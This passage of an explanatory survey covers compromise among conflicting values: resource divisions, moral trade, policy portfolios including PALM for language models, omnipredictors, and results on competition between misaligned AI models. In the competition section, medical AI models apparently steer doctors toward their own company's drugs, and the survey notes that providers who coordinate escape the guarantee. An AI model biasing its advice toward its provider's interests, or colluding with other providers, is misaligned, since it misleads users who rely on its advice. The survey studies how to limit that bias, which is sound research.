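| 99.1% to the linear one, 0.1% to each other | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The second row has the highest sum of fractions, and the third has the highest guaranteed fraction. Moving from an equal division to the third row lowers each satiable system's fraction by 8 percentage points and raises the linear system's by 81.

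This works only because there is a single linear system. With two linear systems and eight satiable ones, the best division guarantees every system a fraction of just under 0.50, and it gives each satiable system only 0.1% of the resource. Giving the satiable systems 1% each instead raises their fractions from 0.50 to 0.91 and lowers those of the linear systems from 0.50 to 0.46. Most people would probably prefer that division, although it guarantees less.

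### Trade between moral views

The parties may reach such a division by trading. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes a case in which most people want a pleasant society on a familiar scale, while a minority wants to maximise total welfare. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, each group gets nearly everything it wants.

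Here the views differ both in how fast they saturate and in which resources they value most, nearby or distant. The second difference alone can let both views get close to their optimum, even without diminishing returns. *Stratified Utopia* (2025) gives an example with two linear value systems. One gets 100 from all the nearby resources and 1 from all the distant ones, and the other gets the reverse. If they split everything equally, each gets 50.5 out of a possible 101. If each takes the kind it values more, each gets 100, or 99% of its optimum.

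Some compromises use the same resources to satisfy both sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result a hybrid good. For example, a society whose members are both blissful and wise could satisfy people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* considers animal welfarists, who want fewer wild animals to suffer, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. If complete victory is worth 100 to each side and each has an even chance of it, each has an expected value of 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as victory, both sides get about 60 for certain.

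Linear views have less to gain from trade. If each has its own best use for every kind of resource, a hybrid good is unlikely to serve both nearly as efficiently as their own best uses would. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two people who want to devote resources to worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

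The fraction a linear view obtains therefore depends mostly on how much its supporters own at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, about one in 100 people with roughly linear preferences does. Even that 1% may disagree about what is good. But a linear view that controls 1% of resources and uses them well still gets 1% of its optimum. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the prospect of resources being divided among views to argue against treating every future as either nearly ideal or nearly worthless.

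### When one side's good is another's harm

In all these divisions, no value system loses anything from how the others use their shares. Suppose instead that there are two satiable value systems, and whatever one builds is a harm by the other's standards. If the harm is proportional to the other's share, with a full share causing a loss of 1, a good compromise is still possible. Each uses about 3% of the resource, the rest stays idle, and each obtains 0.94 of its optimum.

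If the harm saturates as quickly as the benefit, no compromise works. A rival's first 1% then does 91% of the damage the whole unit would do. With equal shares, the harm exactly cancels the benefit, so both sides get 0. Any gain for one side is a loss for the other, as with a specification and its negation.

A reader of *Stratified Utopia* raises a case like this, in which one person sees wild nature as a hell of suffering and another would find living in an AI-managed environment a kind of torture. The author replies that people with the first view usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would accept a deal that gives them influence over distant galaxies. The author admits having no good answer for someone who cares only whether any suffering exists on Earth, but thinks such values are rare. Those values saturate immediately, because once there is any suffering on Earth, more of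 it makes the outcome no worse by that standard.

Groups can also use the possibility of harm to make threats. If one group cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if few threats were carried out, they could destroy most of the value under views that weigh bad outcomes heavily or score them separately. If nobody carried out such threats, they think trade could lead to a mostly great future under all the views they consider except linear ones.

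### Goods that nobody can divide

Diminishing returns don't help when rival values conflict over something that can't be divided. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would grieve if a new Jewish temple were never built there, while others would grieve if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were torn down to make room for one. Extra galaxies may not compensate either side for its loss.

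The damage depends on the site's share of each side's total value. If that share is 30% and both sides get nearly everything else they want, the side that loses the site still gets about 0.70 of its optimum. A coin flip would give each side an expected fraction of about 0.85, though people who regard the site as sacred may refuse to gamble with it.

### When the bargain takes place

Many people may have values that are partly satiable and partly linear. Suppose that for each of ten people, 90% of the possible value comes from a part that saturates like x/(x + 0.001), where x is the person's share of the resources, and the other 10% is linear in x. An equal division gives each person about 0.90 of the optimum. But if they bargain only after everyone is rich enough to have satisfied the satiable part, only the linear part remains to divide, and each person gets a tenth of it. MacAskill and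 Moorhouse warn that bargaining later could therefore make people much harder to satisfy. In this example, though, everyone ends up with about the same total either way, so part of the difference comes from measuring gains from a higher starting point.

A deal also has to last. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future that is good for both humans and digital minds than to stop either side from overriding the other's interests later. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Institutions could block good trades from the start. If a few people hold all the power, everyone else may have nothing to bargain with. Under majority rule, voters may ban something that matters little to them but is almost the only thing a minority values.

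## If one policy is not enough, what is the smallest change that helps?

Adding a second policy can help a lot if someone can choose between the two after learning which value specification is right. In the earlier problem of sharing 10,000 identical jobs between one fast machine and 9,999 slow ones, any one schedule is at least 50 times worse than the best possible on either the total load or the largest load.

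Now suppose the planner keeps two schedules, one that gives every job to the fast machine and one that gives each machine one job. Whichever symmetric monotonic norm turns out to matter, one of these is within a factor of 2 of the best schedule. If the best schedule gives the fast machine at least half of the jobs, the first schedule at most doubles that machine's load and adds no load to the others. If the best schedule gives more than half of the jobs to the slow machines, the second schedule at most doubles their average load and spreads it evenly.

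A portfolio is a small set of policies that contains a near-optimal policy for every value specification being considered. Gupta and colleagues trace the formal definition to their earlier work on facility location, which was prompted by the problem of selecting organ transplant policies.

For K non-negative specifications, m policies can always guarantee each specification at least 1/⌈K/m⌉ of its optimal value. One way is to divide the specifications into m groups of nearly equal size and give each group an equal-chance lottery over its members' best policies. With ten specifications, one policy guarantees 0.1, two guarantee 0.2 and five guarantee 0.5. If the specifications have nothing in common, no set of m policies can guarantee more. A small set can do much better only when one policy suits many specifications.

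### From the average to the worst-off person

Kim and colleagues study a case with this kind of overlap, in which people disagree about how much priority the worst-off stakeholders should get. A p-mean expresses that priority as a number p, which is at most 1:

(average of xᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

Here xᵢ is what stakeholder i receives. The p-mean is the ordinary average at p = 1 and is defined as the geometric mean at p = 0. As p falls towards −∞, it approaches the smallest share. If two people receive 1 and 4, the p-mean is 2.5 at p = 1, 2 at p = 0, 1.6 at p = −1 and 1 at p = −∞.

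Let κ be the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, which must be above zero. A portfolio that obtains at least a fraction α of the best value for every p then needs only about

ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies, however many stakeholders there are. Raising p never lowers a p-mean, so the best policy for one p is worth at least as much at every higher p. It therefore remains good enough until the best achievable value has grown by a factor of 1/α. Between p = −∞ and p = 1, that value grows by at most a factor of κ, so a new policy is necessary only ln κ / ln(1/α) times, rounded up.

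With κ = 1,000, ten policies are enough for a guaranteed fraction of 0.5, 31 for 0.8 and 66 for 0.9. The logarithmic bound for symmetric concave objectives also covers p-means, but with an imbalance of 1,000 it guarantees only 0.045 for a single policy. However, the portfolio bound depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If a reward can be close to zero, κ is very large and the bound is weak.

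To find the policies, the algorithm starts at

p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α),

where N is the number of stakeholders. At p₀, a p-mean is at most 1/α times the smallest share, so the best policy for p₀ is good enough for every lower p as well. A line search then finds how far above p₀ the same policy remains good enough.

For example, suppose that two people can receive (4, 4) under option A, (3, 8) under B or (1, 21) under C, and that α is 0.6. The search starts at p₀ = −1.36, where B is best. It keeps an interval of candidate values for p and stops when B's value at the lower end is at least 60% of the best value at the upper end:

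| Interval | B's value at the lower end | 60% of the best value at the upper end | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.36 to 1 | 4.21 | 6.60 | Raise the lower end to the midpoint |
| −0.18 to 1 | 4.80 | 6.60 | Reduce the upper end to the midpoint |
| −0.18 to 0.41 | 4.80 | 4.30 | Stop |

The search decides which end to move by comparing B's value at the lower end with √0.6, or about 77%, of the best value at the midpoint. If B reaches that level, the search moves the lower end up, and otherwise it moves the upper end down. This stricter test lets the search finish in fewer steps. Except possibly in the last step, the best value still rises by a factor of at least 1/√α before the algorithm adds another policy. The portfolio therefore has at most about twice as many policies as the formula above gives.

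The search stops at p = 0.41, where C is best, and C remains good enough up to p = 1. The portfolio of B and C obtains at least 0.75 of the best value for every p, while no single option guarantees more than 0.5.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to a health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends mothers weekly voice messages. Health workers can also phone a limited number of them, and a policy determines who gets a call. The reward functions favour different age and education groups. With α = 0.60, the algorithm produced three policies that spread the benefits differently across those groups. Staff could compare the three outcomes without having to settle on a value of p.

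The actual fractions were often much higher than the targets. Here they are for portfolios of different sizes in the health programme and two simulations:

| Policies | Health programme | Disaster relief | Taxi service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Largest tested | 1.00 (7 policies) | 1.00 (5 policies) | 0.99 (10 policies) |

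Each fraction compares the portfolio with the best of a fixed collection of trained policies, so better policies may exist outside that collection. In the health programme, one policy was nearly enough. The taxi portfolio got slightly worse when it grew from one policy to two, which the theory does not predict. Kim and colleagues attribute a similar drop at eight policies to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exact optima.

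The line search needs the best policy for many values of p, and finding each one can require a separate training run. Building the seven-policy health portfolio took 69 of these policy calculations. A version that needs less computation fixes the number of calculations in advance and always splits the interval where its estimate of the portfolio's quality is lowest. With seven calculations, it reached a quality of 0.99.

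### Language models with weighted rewards

A p-mean treats all the rewards the same, but a language model's developer may want to give helpfulness more weight than brevity. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a portfolio that covers every possible weighting of a fixed list of rewards. Their algorithm, PALM, works in three stages.

PALM's first stage builds a grid of weightings. It sets the largest weight to 1, chooses the others from a list that starts at 0, jumps to a small positive number s and then rises by a constant ratio 1 + g, and rescales each weighting to add up to 1. With s = 0.2 and g = 0.4, the list is 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1, which gives 13 weightings of two rewards. Constant-ratio spacing avoids the large relative errors that even spacing causes for small weights. For example, if an evenly spaced grid has steps of 0.1,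 one of the nearest points to (0.95, 0.05) is (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. The list jumps from 0 to s because constant-ratio spacing alone would require infinitely many points near zero.

The second stage, called lazy search, avoids training a policy for every point on the grid. Suppose the best policy for the first reward alone scores 1 on that reward and 0.7 on the second, and the best policy for the second reward alone scores 0.8 on the first and 1 on the second. At equal weights, the second policy scores 0.9, and no policy can score above 1 because none scores above 1 on either reward. The developer therefore knows, without training a third policy, that the second policy obtains at least 90% of the best value. More generally, the best achievable value is a convex function of the weights, so its values at a few weightings limit how high it can be in between. PALM trains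 a new policy only where the best achievable value could exceed that of the existing policies by too much, starting where this possible gap is largest.

The third stage removes redundant policies. It repeatedly keeps the policy that is good for the most weightings not yet covered, until every weighting on the grid has a good policy.

The portfolio can never be larger than the grid. With d rewards and m numbers on the list, this means at most

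d · mᵈ⁻¹

policies, which is exponential in the number of rewards. With 16 numbers on the list, four rewards give 14,911 weightings, while 19 rewards would give about 5 × 10²². If each user cares about only a few of the rewards, PALM can build a grid for each small group of rewards instead. For a fixed group size, the bound then grows only polynomially with the total number of rewards.

Similar weightings give every policy similar values, so the reasoning behind the 2ε bound also gives a guarantee for weightings between the grid points. If training finds the best policy at every grid point, the portfolio achieves at least 1 − 2g times the best value for any weighting, minus an amount proportional to s. The proof assumes that average rewards are non-negative. Lazy search and pruning weaken the guarantee slightly.

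Kim and colleagues tested PALM on small language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They compared it with portfolios of the same size that used evenly spaced or random weightings. The table shows the lowest fraction of the best value over a sample of test weightings:

| Rewards | Policies trained by PALM | Policies kept | PALM | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity and helpfulness in mathematics | 6–13 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
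| Helpfulness and safety | 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 14 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Four measures of reply quality | 11–12 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Adding a second policy made a large difference for some rewards. For helpfulness and safety, PALM's lowest fraction rose from 0.56 with one policy to 0.95 with two. For the four quality measures, two policies gave 0.82, compared with 0.51 with evenly spaced weightings.

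These results are stronger than the theory guarantees. The grids in the experiments were so coarse that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. With s = 0.2 and g = 0.4, for instance, the amount subtracted from the best value can exceed that value. The evidence for PALM's quality in these tests therefore comes from the sampled weightings.

The comparison in the table also favours PALM because PALM trained more policies than it kept, while the other methods kept every policy they trained. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the lazy search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid, with a similar number of training runs. For the four quality measures, this raised the fraction from 0.85 to 0.90, so more than half of the improvement came from searching and pruning and the rest from the mixed grid. PALM did not always do better; with two policies for helpfulness and safety, its largest absolute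 loss was 0.053, compared with 0.029 for evenly spaced weightings.

Evenly spaced weights can waste a policy, as one example shows. When asked whether killing rabbits for fun is wrong, the model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 said it is not, which was almost the same reply as that of the model with all its weight on the second reward. The model with the weights PALM chose, 0.70 and 0.30, replied that people generally consider it wrong.

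The four quality measures came from a list of 19. When Kim and colleagues tested the same portfolios on weightings of all 19, the lowest fraction with three policies fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. Many of the 19 are correlated, so a few can represent the rest. The portfolios could still do poorly on a value that correlates with none of the chosen four.

### When a short list cannot exist

Some specification sets need very large portfolios, as Gupta and colleagues prove for ordered norms. An ordered norm sorts people's costs from largest to smallest and adds them up with weights that never increase down the list. For example, it might count the largest cost in full and every other cost at 1%.

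For a single solution, it is enough to check the sum of the k largest costs for every k. This shortcut fails for portfolios. Suppose 10,000 workers must share some work, and three plans are available:

| Plan | Largest workload | Total workload | Largest in full, others at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker does 100 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Every worker does 1 hour | 1 | 10,000 | 101 |
| 100 workers do 2 hours each | 2 | 200 | 4 |

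For every k, either the first or the second plan has the lowest sum of the k largest workloads. But under the norm in the last column, which is a weighted sum of the largest workload and the total, both are about 25 times worse than the third plan. The first plan does badly on one of these quantities and the second does badly on the other, so keeping both plans does not help someone who cares about both quantities at once.

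If the objectives are only the sums of the k largest costs, a portfolio within a factor 1 + ε of optimal needs on the order of (log d)/ε solutions, where d is the number of people. For ordered norms, Gupta and colleagues construct problems in which even a portfolio within a factor of order log d must contain at least

d^(c / log log d)

solutions, for some constant c. This grows more slowly than any fixed power of d but faster than any power of log d, and they call it nearly polynomial.

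The construction divides people into groups, each S times as large as the one before. From one group to the next, the cost per person either stays the same or falls by a factor of S. With L such steps there are 2ᴸ patterns of costs, and each pattern has a matching ordered norm under which its cost is roughly L. The construction then keeps a large collection of these patterns, chosen so that no pattern's costs are at least as high as another's in every group. Under the norm that matches one selected pattern, every other selected pattern costs at least S. Since S is much larger than L, each norm needs its own solution. Lotteries over solutions do not help, because any good lottery for a given norm must choose the matching solution at least three quarters of the time.

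Some problems can be much easier. For identical jobs on d machines of different speeds, a portfolio of about log₂ d schedules is enough to include one within a factor of 8 of optimal for every ordered norm. With 10,000 machines, that is about 15 schedules. The first uses only the fastest machine, the second uses the fastest two, the third uses the fastest four, and so on. The portfolio can be this small because the same ordering of the machines, from fastest to slowest, works for every norm after a small adjustment to their speeds.

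### One prediction, many decisions

A developer can also supply a prediction and leave the choice of action open. Suppose two shop owners must decide whether to put up flood barriers. For the first, needless barriers cost 1 and a flood without barriers costs 9. For the second, the costs are reversed. If an accurate forecast gives a 50% chance of a flood, the first owner can put up barriers and the second can leave them down, and each has an expected cost of 0.5. Giving both owners the same instruction would leave one of them with an expected cost of 4.5, and a coin flip would give each an expected cost of 2.5.

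Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced the general version of this idea in *Omnipredictors* (2021). An omnipredictor is one predictor that competes with the best rule in some class C for every loss function in a large family. The user first states a loss function ℓ(y, t), the loss from action t when the outcome is y. If the outcome is 0 or 1 and the predictor gives a probability q of 1, the user picks the action t that minimises

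q · ℓ(1, t) + (1 − q) · ℓ(0, t).

This step needs no further data or training. With the true probabilities, it would give the best possible action for every loss function, but learning those probabilities exactly is usually impossible. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a weaker property called multicalibration is enough for all convex loss functions that do not change too steeply.

Ordinary calibration, which requires, for example, that floods follow half of all 50% forecasts, is not enough. If shops by the river always flood and shops on the hill never do, a forecast of 50% for every shop may be calibrated, but a rule that uses location does far better. Multicalibration also requires that, among cases with the same forecast, no rule in C correlates with the outcome. During training, an algorithm finds a rule in C that still correlates with the errors, corrects the forecasts and repeats.

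This works because, among cases with forecast q, any rule c in C is uncorrelated with the outcome, so its average action m is the same whether the outcome is 1 or 0. For a convex loss, replacing varying actions with their average never raises the expected loss, so the rule's expected loss is at least q · ℓ(1, m) + (1 − q) · ℓ(0, m). The user's chosen action minimises this expression over m, so it does at least as well as c. In practice the correlations are only close to zero, which adds a small error.

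One prediction can serve shop owners with rival loss functions because they disagree about costs, not about the probability of a flood. Choosing one action for both owners means trading one's losses against the other's, while a forecast lets each make their own trade-off. But the guarantee compares the predictor only with the rules in C, and it covers only losses that depend on the outcome it predicts. A flood forecast is of little use to someone who mainly cares whether the barriers look ugly, unless they already know how the barriers will look.

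Later work extends the idea to more complex decisions. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) lets users choose constraints as well as a loss function after training, as long as the developer knew which groups of people the constraints might refer to. *Making Decisions Under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) covers decisions that affect the outcome being predicted, as when a bank's interest rate affects whether a borrower repays. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for predicting many quantities at once for several decision makers with different goals. These extensions bring the idea closer to the situation of an AI system that chooses actions, but the system must then predict the consequences of actions it may seldom have tried.

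### Competition between misaligned models

A user with access to several AI models, none of which has the right values, can sometimes do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and state of the world.

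In their example, a doctor consults medical AI models from drug companies. Each model's utility rewards patient recovery but also favors its own company's drug. Suppose there are five companies, and each model's utility includes a bonus of 0.4 for its own company's drug. The average bonus is then 0.08 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the average of the five utilities ranks treatments exactly as the doctor does. If one company stays out of the market, the average bonus is 0.1 for four of the drugs and 0 for the fifth. Subtracting 0.05 from the average utility leaves a mismatch of 0.05 in each direction, so ε is at most 0.05.

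Each provider first commits to a rule for how its model will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights at release. The user sees these rules, talks to all the models and then acts. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its own rule alone, the user's expected utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give. In the example with the missing company, the doctor loses at most 0.1 in expected utility.

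The proof considers what would happen if one provider switched to the conversation rule of a perfectly aligned model:

1. The user could ignore all the other models, and so would do at least as well as with an aligned model alone.
2. In equilibrium, no provider would gain from this switch. If the user would make the same decisions whichever provider switched, the weighted average of the providers' utilities would not rise either.
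3. That average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from a constant. The switch therefore could not raise the user's utility by more than 2ε, so the user must already be within 2ε of the aligned level.

The user does not need to know the weights in the average, but step 2 requires that the user's decisions not depend on which provider switched. This condition holds if an aligned model could tell the user enough to identify the best action. Collina and colleagues also prove versions with weaker requirements. In one, the user tests every model and then uses only the best, and the guarantee needs no assumption about what the user can learn.

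Two experiments tested the convex-hull condition. In the first, which used 1,000 ethical scenarios, a language model with a hand-written prompt stood in for the human, and up to 100 rephrasings of the prompt produced the "misaligned" models. The second used people's average film ratings as the human utility. In both, the best weighted average of the models' utilities was much closer to the human utility than any single model's was. In the computed equilibria of a simplified game where the user picks one model, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

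These tests don't establish that real companies' interests surround those of their users. Rephrasings of one prompt are likely to err in different directions around the same target, so their errors tend to cancel out. But if every provider benefits when users spend more time with its model, any weighted average of the providers' interests will have the same bias. The theorem also doesn't cover providers that coordinate, because a Nash equilibrium accounts only for changes that one provider makes alone.

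### What someone must know at the time of use

All these approaches delay part of the decision until somebody has more information:

| Approach | What the developer provides | What someone must supply later |
|---|---|---|
| Single compromise policy | One policy | Nothing |
| Portfolio | A few policies | A choice between them |
| Omnipredictor | Predictions of outcomes | A loss function |
| Competing models | Several models with different biases | The user's own values and judgement |

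Kim and colleagues point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model that results from weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With a portfolio, the user can read replies from a few models and pick one without setting any weights. The user must still recognise good behaviour, which may be hard if the effects of a reply appear much later.

Having several policies is most useful to people who disagree when each person can use a different one. Two readers can use models that write summaries of different lengths, or one model can adjust the length automatically if it is given each user's group. But ARMMAN has one team of health workers and can follow only one calling policy at a time. A portfolio lets its staff compare the options, but doesn't help the people who are worse off under the policy the staff choose.

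If the right values are still unknown when the system acts, nobody can reliably choose the right policy from a portfolio. When no values are negative, picking one of m policies at random guarantees only 1/m of the fraction that the portfolio guarantees. In PALM's mathematics test, three policies obtained 0.98 of the best value when someone picked the right one for each weighting, so a random pick guarantees only about 0.33. The best single policy that PALM selected obtained 0.92 without anyone having to choose.
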